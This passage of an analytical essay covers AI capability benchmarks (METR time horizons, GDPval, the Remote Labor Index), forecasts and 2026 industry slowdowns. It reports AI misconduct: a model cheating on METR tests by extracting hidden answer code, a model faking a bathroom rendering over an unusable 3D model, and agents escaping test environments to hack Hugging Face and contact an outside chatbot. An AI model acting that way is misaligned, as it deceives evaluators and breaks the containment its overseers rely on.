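In the second row, a better record on very short tasks counterintuitively gives a shorter time horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so if a model fails a few of them, the whole fitted curve flattens and the task length at which it predicts 50% success increases. The drop in the last row comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose tasks are public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of optimisation problem, so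 METR suspects that a handful of tasks simply has a large effect.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated times fall within a factor of four. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. Because of this noise, the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

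On May 8, 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

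On November 20, 2026, METR published a harder set of tests that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier figures, which were measured in minutes and hours.

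METR also tested judgement in the same update, and the results were weaker. In one task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There are too few judgement tasks to estimate a doubling time.

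### Where office work differs from the tests

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with full instructions and a program that marks the result. This difference shows up in several ways, most of which METR itself describes.

The people METR times have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need far less time. In the bank reconciliation from the first section, an accountant who remembers that the supplier is slow to cash cheques finds the $1,200 difference immediately, while a newcomer has to search for it. So an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

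The test tasks are also less messy than real work. The journalist Nathan Witkin quotes a list of differences that Kwa and colleagues drew up themselves. Their tasks involve no other people or agents to negotiate with and seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test can often try again, but one that pays the wrong supplier has lost the money. In the original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, which goes too far. The tests do track improvement at long chains of dependent steps, and models that improved only at tidy programming would still matter to many programmers. But Witkin is right that a horizon in hours can't be read as hours of somebody's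 job.

Grading also matters, because an automatic test checks whether code works, while a colleague cares too about whether it is readable and follows the team's conventions. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, the people who maintain the software would reject about half of the solutions that pass the automatic checks.

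The values also apply mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

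Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside AI companies to estimate the length of tasks that agents there complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Part of the difference could come from whom METR times to measure task length. It times generally skilled programmers, and Naam mentions estimates that an expert in a field may be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, messiness and other causes would explain only the remaining factor of three or four.

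Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the chart implies, and here a lot depends on the success rate he chose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to these figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not far from METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises by less than a third, because success improved so much on the longer tasks that the curve became flatter. This calculation is rough, since each month has only two data points and none is near 80%. It suggests that agents at OpenAI got better at hard research tasks about as fast as METR's trend,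 though from a much lower level, while their reliability on short tasks improved slowly.

### Rising success across ordinary occupations

A study outside software shows more gradual progress. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026) tested models on more than 3,000 text tasks from US occupations and collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% in late 2025. The gains were spread broadly across task lengths, whereas METR's chart shows models mastering short tasks first and then longer ones.

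The starting points differ even more than the rates of change. GPT-4o, a leading model of mid-2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on METR's revised tasks. With a slope of 0.6, that implies about a 10% chance of finishing a three-and-a-half-hour task. GPT-5 had reached about 50% by August 2025. Over roughly the same period, success on occupational tasks of this length rose from 50% to 65%.

The kind of work probably explains much of this. A person may need four hours to write a report because reading and drafting are slow, while a language model can produce one in a single attempt. A four-hour programming task more often takes that long because each fix exposes another problem, so an early mistake can ruin the work that follows. If so, length would be a good guide to difficulty in programming but a poor one in much office writing. The studies also measured success differently, since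 METR used programs that check for a specific result and the occupational study relied on workers' judgement.

The time horizon is not a useful unit when task length is a poor guide to difficulty. If the slope, which measures how strongly success depends on length, is 0.6, METR's formula converts the rise from 50% to 65% success on tasks of three and a half hours into a horizon of about 10 hours, nearly three times as long. If the slope is 0.1, so that success hardly depends on length, the same rise gives a horizon of about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. That second figure does not show that the model can do a year-long project.

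The choice of scale also affects how sudden progress looks. A success rate has to level off eventually, while a time horizon can keep doubling. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no available measure of AI has units in which equal steps mean equal improvements. If so, neither the steep line nor the gentle one shows the true speed of progress, and an upward bend in one curve doesn't by itself mean that the two studies contradict each other.

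Both can therefore be right about their own tasks, but they imply different experiences for workers. On METR's pattern, AI can go from mostly failing at a kind of project to mostly succeeding within a year or two. On the occupational pattern, workers see AI get somewhat more dependable at nearly everything they write, with fewer abrupt changes. OpenAI's figures have features of both. Success rose about as evenly as in the occupational study, by 23 points on the shorter research tasks and 22 on the longer ones, but this took seven months rather than more than a year. The occupational data end in late 2025, so they don't cover models released in 2026.

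## How much paid remote work can AI do now?

The best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects mentioned in the first section, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. On GDPval, a test of shorter office tasks such as reports and spreadsheets, experts preferred the best model's work to a professional's more often than not by February 2026. Both tests compare AI's finished work with a professional's, so they are closer to paid work than most of the programming tests in the previous section.

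### GDPval and office documents

OpenAI designed *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover a broad range of office work. It includes occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations range from software developers to audio technicians, and their workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

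Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and the expert's own finished work. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work and chose the one that better met the request. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from AI, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

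In the first results, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. The rate for OpenAI's models had risen from about 10% to 35% in a year, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Models lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions, but some failures were easy to fix. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work, including by viewing its pages as images, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

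By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, as Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report. That left little room to show further progress against professionals, and newer rankings compare models with each other instead. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives each model an Elo rating, a chess-style score based on head-to-head results. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win with probability

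P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, leads with 1866 points. Claude Opus 5, released in July, has 1730, so Opus 5.5 should win about 69% of comparisons between the two. Models are still improving at these tasks, but the ratings don't measure them against people. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI has also moved to longer assignments in an internal successor, GDPval v2, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor.

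### The Remote Labor Index and freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from jobs freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for a sample of past work. After checking the samples and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design, music and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

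On average, the projects took the professionals 28.9 hours and cost $633. A few large projects pull up both averages. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Three human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Each evaluator rates the AI's work as worse than the professional's and unacceptable, equally good and acceptable, or better. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority places in the last two groups. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

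The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all of the work fails, as the early work did. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of it at random would agree 95% of the time. Agreement is harder when much of the work is borderline, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as AI improved.

The best agent at launch, Manus, completed six of the projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total. Across all the agents, 46% of the deliverables were poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

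### A faked bathroom and an overgenerous judge

In one architecture project, the client asked for a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The client supplied a scanned property plan, site photographs and measurements. A professional would build a 3D model of the room and produce the pictures from it, so they match the plan.

In one project described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures, and a builder couldn't have used it to build the room in the picture. Claude Fable 5 did better on the same project, but its work still fell short of what a client would accept.

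An evaluator has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to catch the fake. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that could in principle do this, since it opens files in real applications and inspects them as a client would. The center adjusted the judge to match the human evaluators' overall score on four earlier models, then tried it on two new models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
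|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The human evaluators had therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that the AI judge accepted. The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors to the judge being weak at operating professional software, as are the agents it grades. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its grades can help show which model is better, but not how often a model does acceptable work.

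GDPval's automated grader looks more reliable. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. But a grader that usually agrees with people on individual cases can still get the overall score badly wrong. For example, an AI judge could agree with people on 88% of GPT-5.5's projects and still almost triple the model's score, if it wrongly accepted the other 12%.

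### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Progress on the Remote Labor Index came in jumps. The best score in February 2026 was only 4.2%, by Claude Opus 4.6. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported in mid-2026 that the best score had "barely moved". In July, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%.

That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that the score would have been 14.6% even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard now give the score as 15.8%.

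The agent software had also changed. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little useful software installed. Their budget was $30, according to Scale Labs. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a graphics processor when they needed one. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for revision.

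Some of the rise from 2.5% therefore came from better software and longer working time. These can't explain all of it, since Opus 4.8 scored only about half as much as Fable 5 with much the same setup, though with a smaller budget.

The next jump was larger. Anthropic puts Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, at 17.9% and Fable 5.2, released in November, at 41.3%. Fable 5.2 ran at high reasoning effort, which is below its maximum setting. On the same list, Claude Opus 5.5 is at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra is at 20.8%.

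Better 3D design is probably part of the reason. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists a score of 75 without tools for Fable 5.2 on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 49 for the best earlier Claude model. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, the score rose only from 87 to 89. Fable 5.2 seems much better at making what many of these projects require, but only slightly better at operating a computer.

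### Extending the curve

A logistic curve is a natural first guess for a percentage that must level off by 100%. If p is the automation rate and t is the number of months since October 2025, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

Using natural logarithms, the left side is −3.66 for 2.5%, −1.67 for 15.8% and −0.35 for 41.3%. The best-fitting straight line for these values, at 0, 9 and 13 months, has a = −3.72 and b = 0.249. On this line, the odds of success double about every 2.8 months, and the automation rate passes 50% in January 2027 and 90% in October 2027.

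Small changes to the method move those dates a long way:

| Data used | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 and February 2026 | February 2028 | June 2029 |
| October 2025, July 2026 and November 2026 | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| July 2026 and November 2026 | December 2026 | July 2027 |
| The same three points, with a ceiling of 70% | February 2027 | Never |

A forecaster could have calculated the first row in February 2026. They would have predicted a score of about one in eight for November, less than a third of the actual score.

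The last row shows a different weakness, which is that two very different forecasts fit the data almost equally well. A curve that levels off at 70% misses the three points by at most four percentage points, and one that rises to 100% misses them by at most three. A ceiling below 100% is plausible, because even a second professional wouldn't match the first on every project.

A score of 41.3% on 240 projects has a margin of error of about six points either way. The three results also used different budgets and software, so the curve reflects both progress in the models and changes in how developers and evaluators ran them. The results show that scores can rise very quickly, but they aren't enough to predict when scores will reach 90%.

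### Why one test gave 74% and the other 4%

In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham compare both with APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The agents tested must find what they need among many irrelevant files.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
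| Typical output | Office documents | Text answers | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Who judges | Human experts | AI with a checklist | Human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length explains less of the difference in agents' scores than one might expect. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but not the highest score, though its tasks were deliberately made harder for models. Within the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer, so the Center for AI Safety chose not to calculate a time horizon. The agents it tested could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

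The GDPval and Remote Labor Index briefs differ more in how much they leave open. One GDPval task asks for a one-page stage plan for a touring band and specifies each musician's microphones and speakers, the labels to use and the page layout. A Remote Labor Index project asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only a voiceover. The agent has to invent the characters, scenes and timing, and a poor choice in any of these can make the result look unprofessional.

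The file types matter too. A language model can write a document or spreadsheet through code, but it needs to watch an animation or hear a song to notice what is wrong with it. Early agents also struggled with graphical software. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the freelance projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it used a mouse and keyboard. The agents' Linux desktops couldn't run Photoshop or Fusion 360, two programs that designers commonly use, so the agents used less capable substitutes.

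As a result, the two tests can rank the same models differently. Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but slightly lower on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval (1830 points to 1866, a difference within the margin of error). A company that mainly needs reports would gain little by choosing Fable 5.2 over Opus 5.5, even though Fable 5.2 is far better at freelance design.

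The tests also apply different standards. GDPval's graders choose the better of two pieces of work, so a flawed report can win if the professional's is worse. The Remote Labor Index also requires that a client would accept the result. A strict standard can sharply lower scores even in office work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments and passes an attempt only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. The accounting test in the first section showed a similar gap between partly and fully correct work.

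### Colleagues, experience and responsibility

The automation rate of 41.3% applies only to the kinds of work that the Remote Labor Index tests, not to remote work as a whole. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leans towards work that an evaluator can look at or listen to. It leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that depends on talking to a client or working in a team. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people, a company's private software or knowledge that nobody has written down. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, they did worse.

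Every task in both tests also starts from scratch, so neither test shows whether an agent would build up the kind of background knowledge that the accountant in the first section had, if given the chance.

Failure costs the agent nothing in either test, but it does cost a client. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails. This saves money only if

cost of the attempt + cost of checking it < chance of success × freelancer's price

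For the median $200 project, the client could afford to spend up to $5 on having AI attempt the work and checking the result if AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, $32 if it succeeds 15.8% of the time, and $83 if it succeeds 41.3% of the time. This assumes that AI is as likely to succeed on a $200 project as on any other, and that the client notices every failure. A client who misses a fault in a floor plan may later have to pay for building work to fix it.

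Some 2026 tests come closer to a real job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None of the models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI is a small research organisation and doesn't represent all employers, but a drop-in remote worker would have to succeed in existing workplaces like this one.

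Andon Labs' Vending-Bench tests agents on running a business for a simulated year, dealing with suppliers and customers. Fable 5.2 did poorly, according to thezvi. It paid 40% more for its stock, struggled with memory and placed orders too small to earn bulk discounts. It also suspected, in a sense correctly, that complaints and supplier failures were tests. Its caution may therefore partly reflect the artificial setting, but that wouldn't explain its trouble with memory, which a real employer would notice within weeks.

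## What could slow the gains over the next decade?

In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that growth in reinforcement learning (RL) compute, one source of fast progress, would slow within about a year. OpenAI had apparently used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and it released o3 only four months after o1. Epoch AI argued that developers couldn't sustain this pace because RL would soon need as much compute as the largest training runs, and after that it could grow only as fast as those runs did.

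### When reinforcement learning catches up

The best public figure came from DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI put its RL stage at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost around $1 million. The largest training runs of any kind used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and were growing about fourfold a year. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, the two would meet after t months, where

6 × 10²³ × 10^(t/4) = 10²⁶ × 4^(t/12)

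Taking logarithms gives 23.78 + 0.25t = 26 + 0.05t, so t is about 11 months.

The starting figure is uncertain, but this has little effect on the timing. Khatri and colleagues' figure for R1-Zero, 3.75% of pre-training compute, implies about a fifth as much RL compute as Epoch AI's estimate. Starting from that lower figure, RL compute catches up less than four months later, because tenfold growth closes a fivefold gap quickly.

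Once the two meet, the next tenfold increase in RL compute takes 20 months instead of four. By Ord's rule of thumb, each such increase adds about 15 points on a mathematics test, so gains from RL compute would fall from about 45 points a year to 9.

At xAI, RL compute had apparently caught up with pre-training compute by July 2025, two months after the forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little for outsiders to tell when the same happened there. Pre-training also kept growing. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Claude Mythos Preview took around 10²⁷ FLOP, which is roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute. Greenblatt also guessed that larger or better pre-training explained much of the model's improvement.

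Epoch AI also thought that progress might slow once RL caught up, but progress hasn't slowed so far. Anthropic tracks its models on a capabilities index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. With Mythos Preview, growth on the index rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. The estimates vary this widely because they depend heavily on one model, and Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fell back onto the old trend. But the faster pace lasted. According to Scripps News, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and ruled out growth in training compute as the reason.

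Epoch AI was probably right about compute and, so far, wrong about the slowdown. It had allowed for this outcome, noting that better data and algorithms might have driven most of the progress and could continue to do so. Forecasts based on a single input have been less accurate than the expectations of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the overall trend over three years had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

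### Chips, power and money

Training compute cannot grow fourfold a year indefinitely, because each increase requires more chips, electricity and money. In June 2026, two of Anthropic's leaders named chip fabrication, the electricity grid and the bandwidth between chips as possible constraints on AI progress, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

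A rough calculation shows when money would become a problem. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, so a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $2 billion. The table starts with a run of that size in 2026 and multiplies compute by four each year. The last column assumes the price of compute falls by 30% a year.

| Year | Largest training run (FLOP) | Cost at constant prices | Cost with falling prices |
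|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 × 10²⁷ | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | $32 billion | $16 billion |
| 2030 | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | $510 billion | $120 billion |
| 2032 | 4.1 × 10³⁰ | $8.2 trillion | $960 billion |
| 2035 | 2.6 × 10³² | $520 trillion | $21 trillion |

A very rich company might be able to afford the 2030 run, but no company could pay for the 2035 one. The table also leaves out the cost of experiments, and Epoch AI warned that finding out which problems and rewards work could cost far more than the final run.

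Power becomes a problem at about the same time. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 30% of that in training, so finishing 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take about 390,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use about 540 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The 2030 run would need about 35 gigawatts, even if chips by then did four times as much work per watt. Developers could split a run across several sites, which requires fast links between them, or spread it over more months, which delays the model.

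In 2026 these limits were still some way off. METR found no shortage of computing power holding Anthropic back. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) quotes Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip designer Broadcom, calling demand for AI computing "very durable", though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Better algorithms can delay the limit by getting more out of the same chips, but fourfold growth would still become unaffordable in the early 2030s unless AI itself made the economy much larger.

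### Enough problems to learn from

Reinforcement learning also needs problems, and Epoch AI doubted that developers could find, write or generate enough varied ones. A problem is useful only when some attempts at it succeed and others fail. If a model solves it with probability p and makes 16 attempts, the chance of such a mix is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

At a 50% success rate, nearly every batch of attempts is useful. The useful share falls to 56% at a 95% success rate and to 15% at 99%. A set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model masters it, and this happens sooner when the model improves faster.

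Developers can partly make up for this by reusing solutions. Once a program has confirmed that an answer is correct, they can train other models on the reasoning behind it. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on R1's reasoning, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on o3-mini's. This spreads abilities that some model already has, but it doesn't supply harder problems.

For office work, developers may be able to gather training tasks more cheaply by buying finished freelance projects than by commissioning new ones. R1-Zero's training used about 333,000 questions, if none repeated. Commissioning that many projects at the Remote Labor Index's average price of $633 would cost about $211 million. Existing work bought for the index cost an average of $41 per project, and at that price the total would be about $14 million. A large developer could afford either sum, but buying existing work would require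 enough freelancers with suitable projects and the right to sell them.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that this limit has loosened. METR found no shortage of data at Anthropic, and the jump in Remote Labor Index scores shows that models can get much better at projects unlike mathematics problems.

### Work that is expensive to grade

Checking attempts at office work costs far more than collecting the projects. A program can check a sum almost for free, but GDPval's experts needed slightly more than an hour to make each comparison. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts in training. Grading that many by hand, at an hour each, would take about 2,700 years of full-time work and cost $270 million at $50 an hour.

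Writing for Epoch AI in early 2025, Matthew Barnett used this difference to predict that reasoning models would excel at what he called pure reasoning tasks. For these tasks, the pre-training data contain a lot of relevant knowledge, and a program or another model can easily verify the answer. He included some work without formal proofs, such as legal writing and financial modelling, because good examples are easy to recognise. But he thought most valuable work fell outside this category and would remain hard to automate for a long time.

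Barnett gave a 3 in 5 chance that AI would surpass top mathematicians by the end of 2027. To pass his test, an AI given 30 days to prove or disprove any mathematical statement would have to be right more often than any individual mathematician. Progress since then supports his forecast. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as the best evidence of how far ahead the two leading American AI companies are. One proof doesn't settle whether AI would do better than top mathematicians on an average statement, but AI clearly became good at mathematics early, as Barnett expected.

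Barnett's forecast for other work looks too cautious. He expected AI to be superhuman at logic while still struggling to operate ordinary business software, but Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89 on OSWorld, which tests how well AI can operate a computer. His main example of work that would be hard to automate was video editing, yet scores have risen quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which includes video and animation.

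Part of the explanation may be that models can now grade work against a rubric, which makes grading cheaper. But if a developer trained a model against a judge as lenient as the Center for AI Safety's, the model would learn to produce more attractive pictures of bathrooms without learning to design ones that could be built.

Weak transfer could therefore still plausibly slow AI's gains on work that requires judgement, where models also did worse in METR's tests. According to Scripps News, METR cautions that the acceleration it found at Anthropic may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade. If so, AI would improve much faster at programming than at management or auditing.

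### Learning on the job

Barnett also listed long-term memory among the breakthroughs AI still needed. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so an agent that works at a company for six months keeps what it learned only in its input or in notes it can look up.

Situational Awareness's conversion of tokens to thinking time implies that a million-token input holds only about a month of a person's thinking, and less once it includes documents the agent has read. Notes can easily store the rest, but the agent has to recognise when it needs them. When a second invoice arrives, the accountant from the first section remembers that the supplier tends to bill twice, whereas an agent with that fact in a file has to think to look for it.

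Developers could instead update the model's weights with a company's own data, but everyday work provides much weaker feedback than RL training. A company reconciles its March accounts once, while R1-Zero had 16 scored attempts at every question. Errors might also go unnoticed for months.

Models can work for longer without help. Forecasting AI Futures quotes early testers of Mythos Preview who said they could "set and forget" it on tasks lasting many hours. But completing a long task is different from getting better at a job over several months. Fable 5.2 still struggled with memory in Vending-Bench's simulated shop. Learning on the job is the limit discussed here with the least evidence of progress, and it matters more for replacing an employee than for completing a freelance project.

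### Developers slowing themselves

Developers also began to slow down deliberately in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. In August, OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned RL run on hold, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning as rapid AI progress raises safety, alignment*. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring.

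A second pause followed in September, after an agent that OpenAI was training in a supposedly offline environment reached the web and contacted another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training restarted on October 1 without internet access. OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored web pages for its agents to practise on, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

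On September 12, between the two pauses, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He wanted outside evaluators working inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally agreements with countries such as China. He did not propose to stop training. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

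Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the Anthropic CEO's proposal to slow AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman joined him in promising to admit independent evaluators, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

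The governments with the most influence over a slowdown were hostile to the idea. President Donald Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" and refused to risk America's lead over China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sided with him. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, described the proposed slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Other critics doubted the companies' motives. The investor Michael Burry argued that a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors, as Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down on their own if their models were dangerous, without seeking special treatment from regulators. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits that the leading companies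 negotiated among themselves.

For a forecast, the motives matter less than whether companies will slow down much while their competitors keep going. According to Asianet Newsable, the analyst Gene Munster expected them to slow from "200 mph" to 195. A slowdown that small would delay an advance two years away by less than three weeks.

Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every four months, delaying the whole trend by six weeks would make those tasks about a fifth shorter at any given date.

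Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new leading model to help build later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that 14 days is far too short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that only six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei asked for. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for research during each wait.

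In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would include such speed limits, though he still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the principles but doubts that the required reports and tests would restrain a company determined to get around them. Voluntary measures have so far caused delays of weeks or months. A delay of years would probably require binding rules in the United States and some agreement with China.

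### If compute growth halves after 2030

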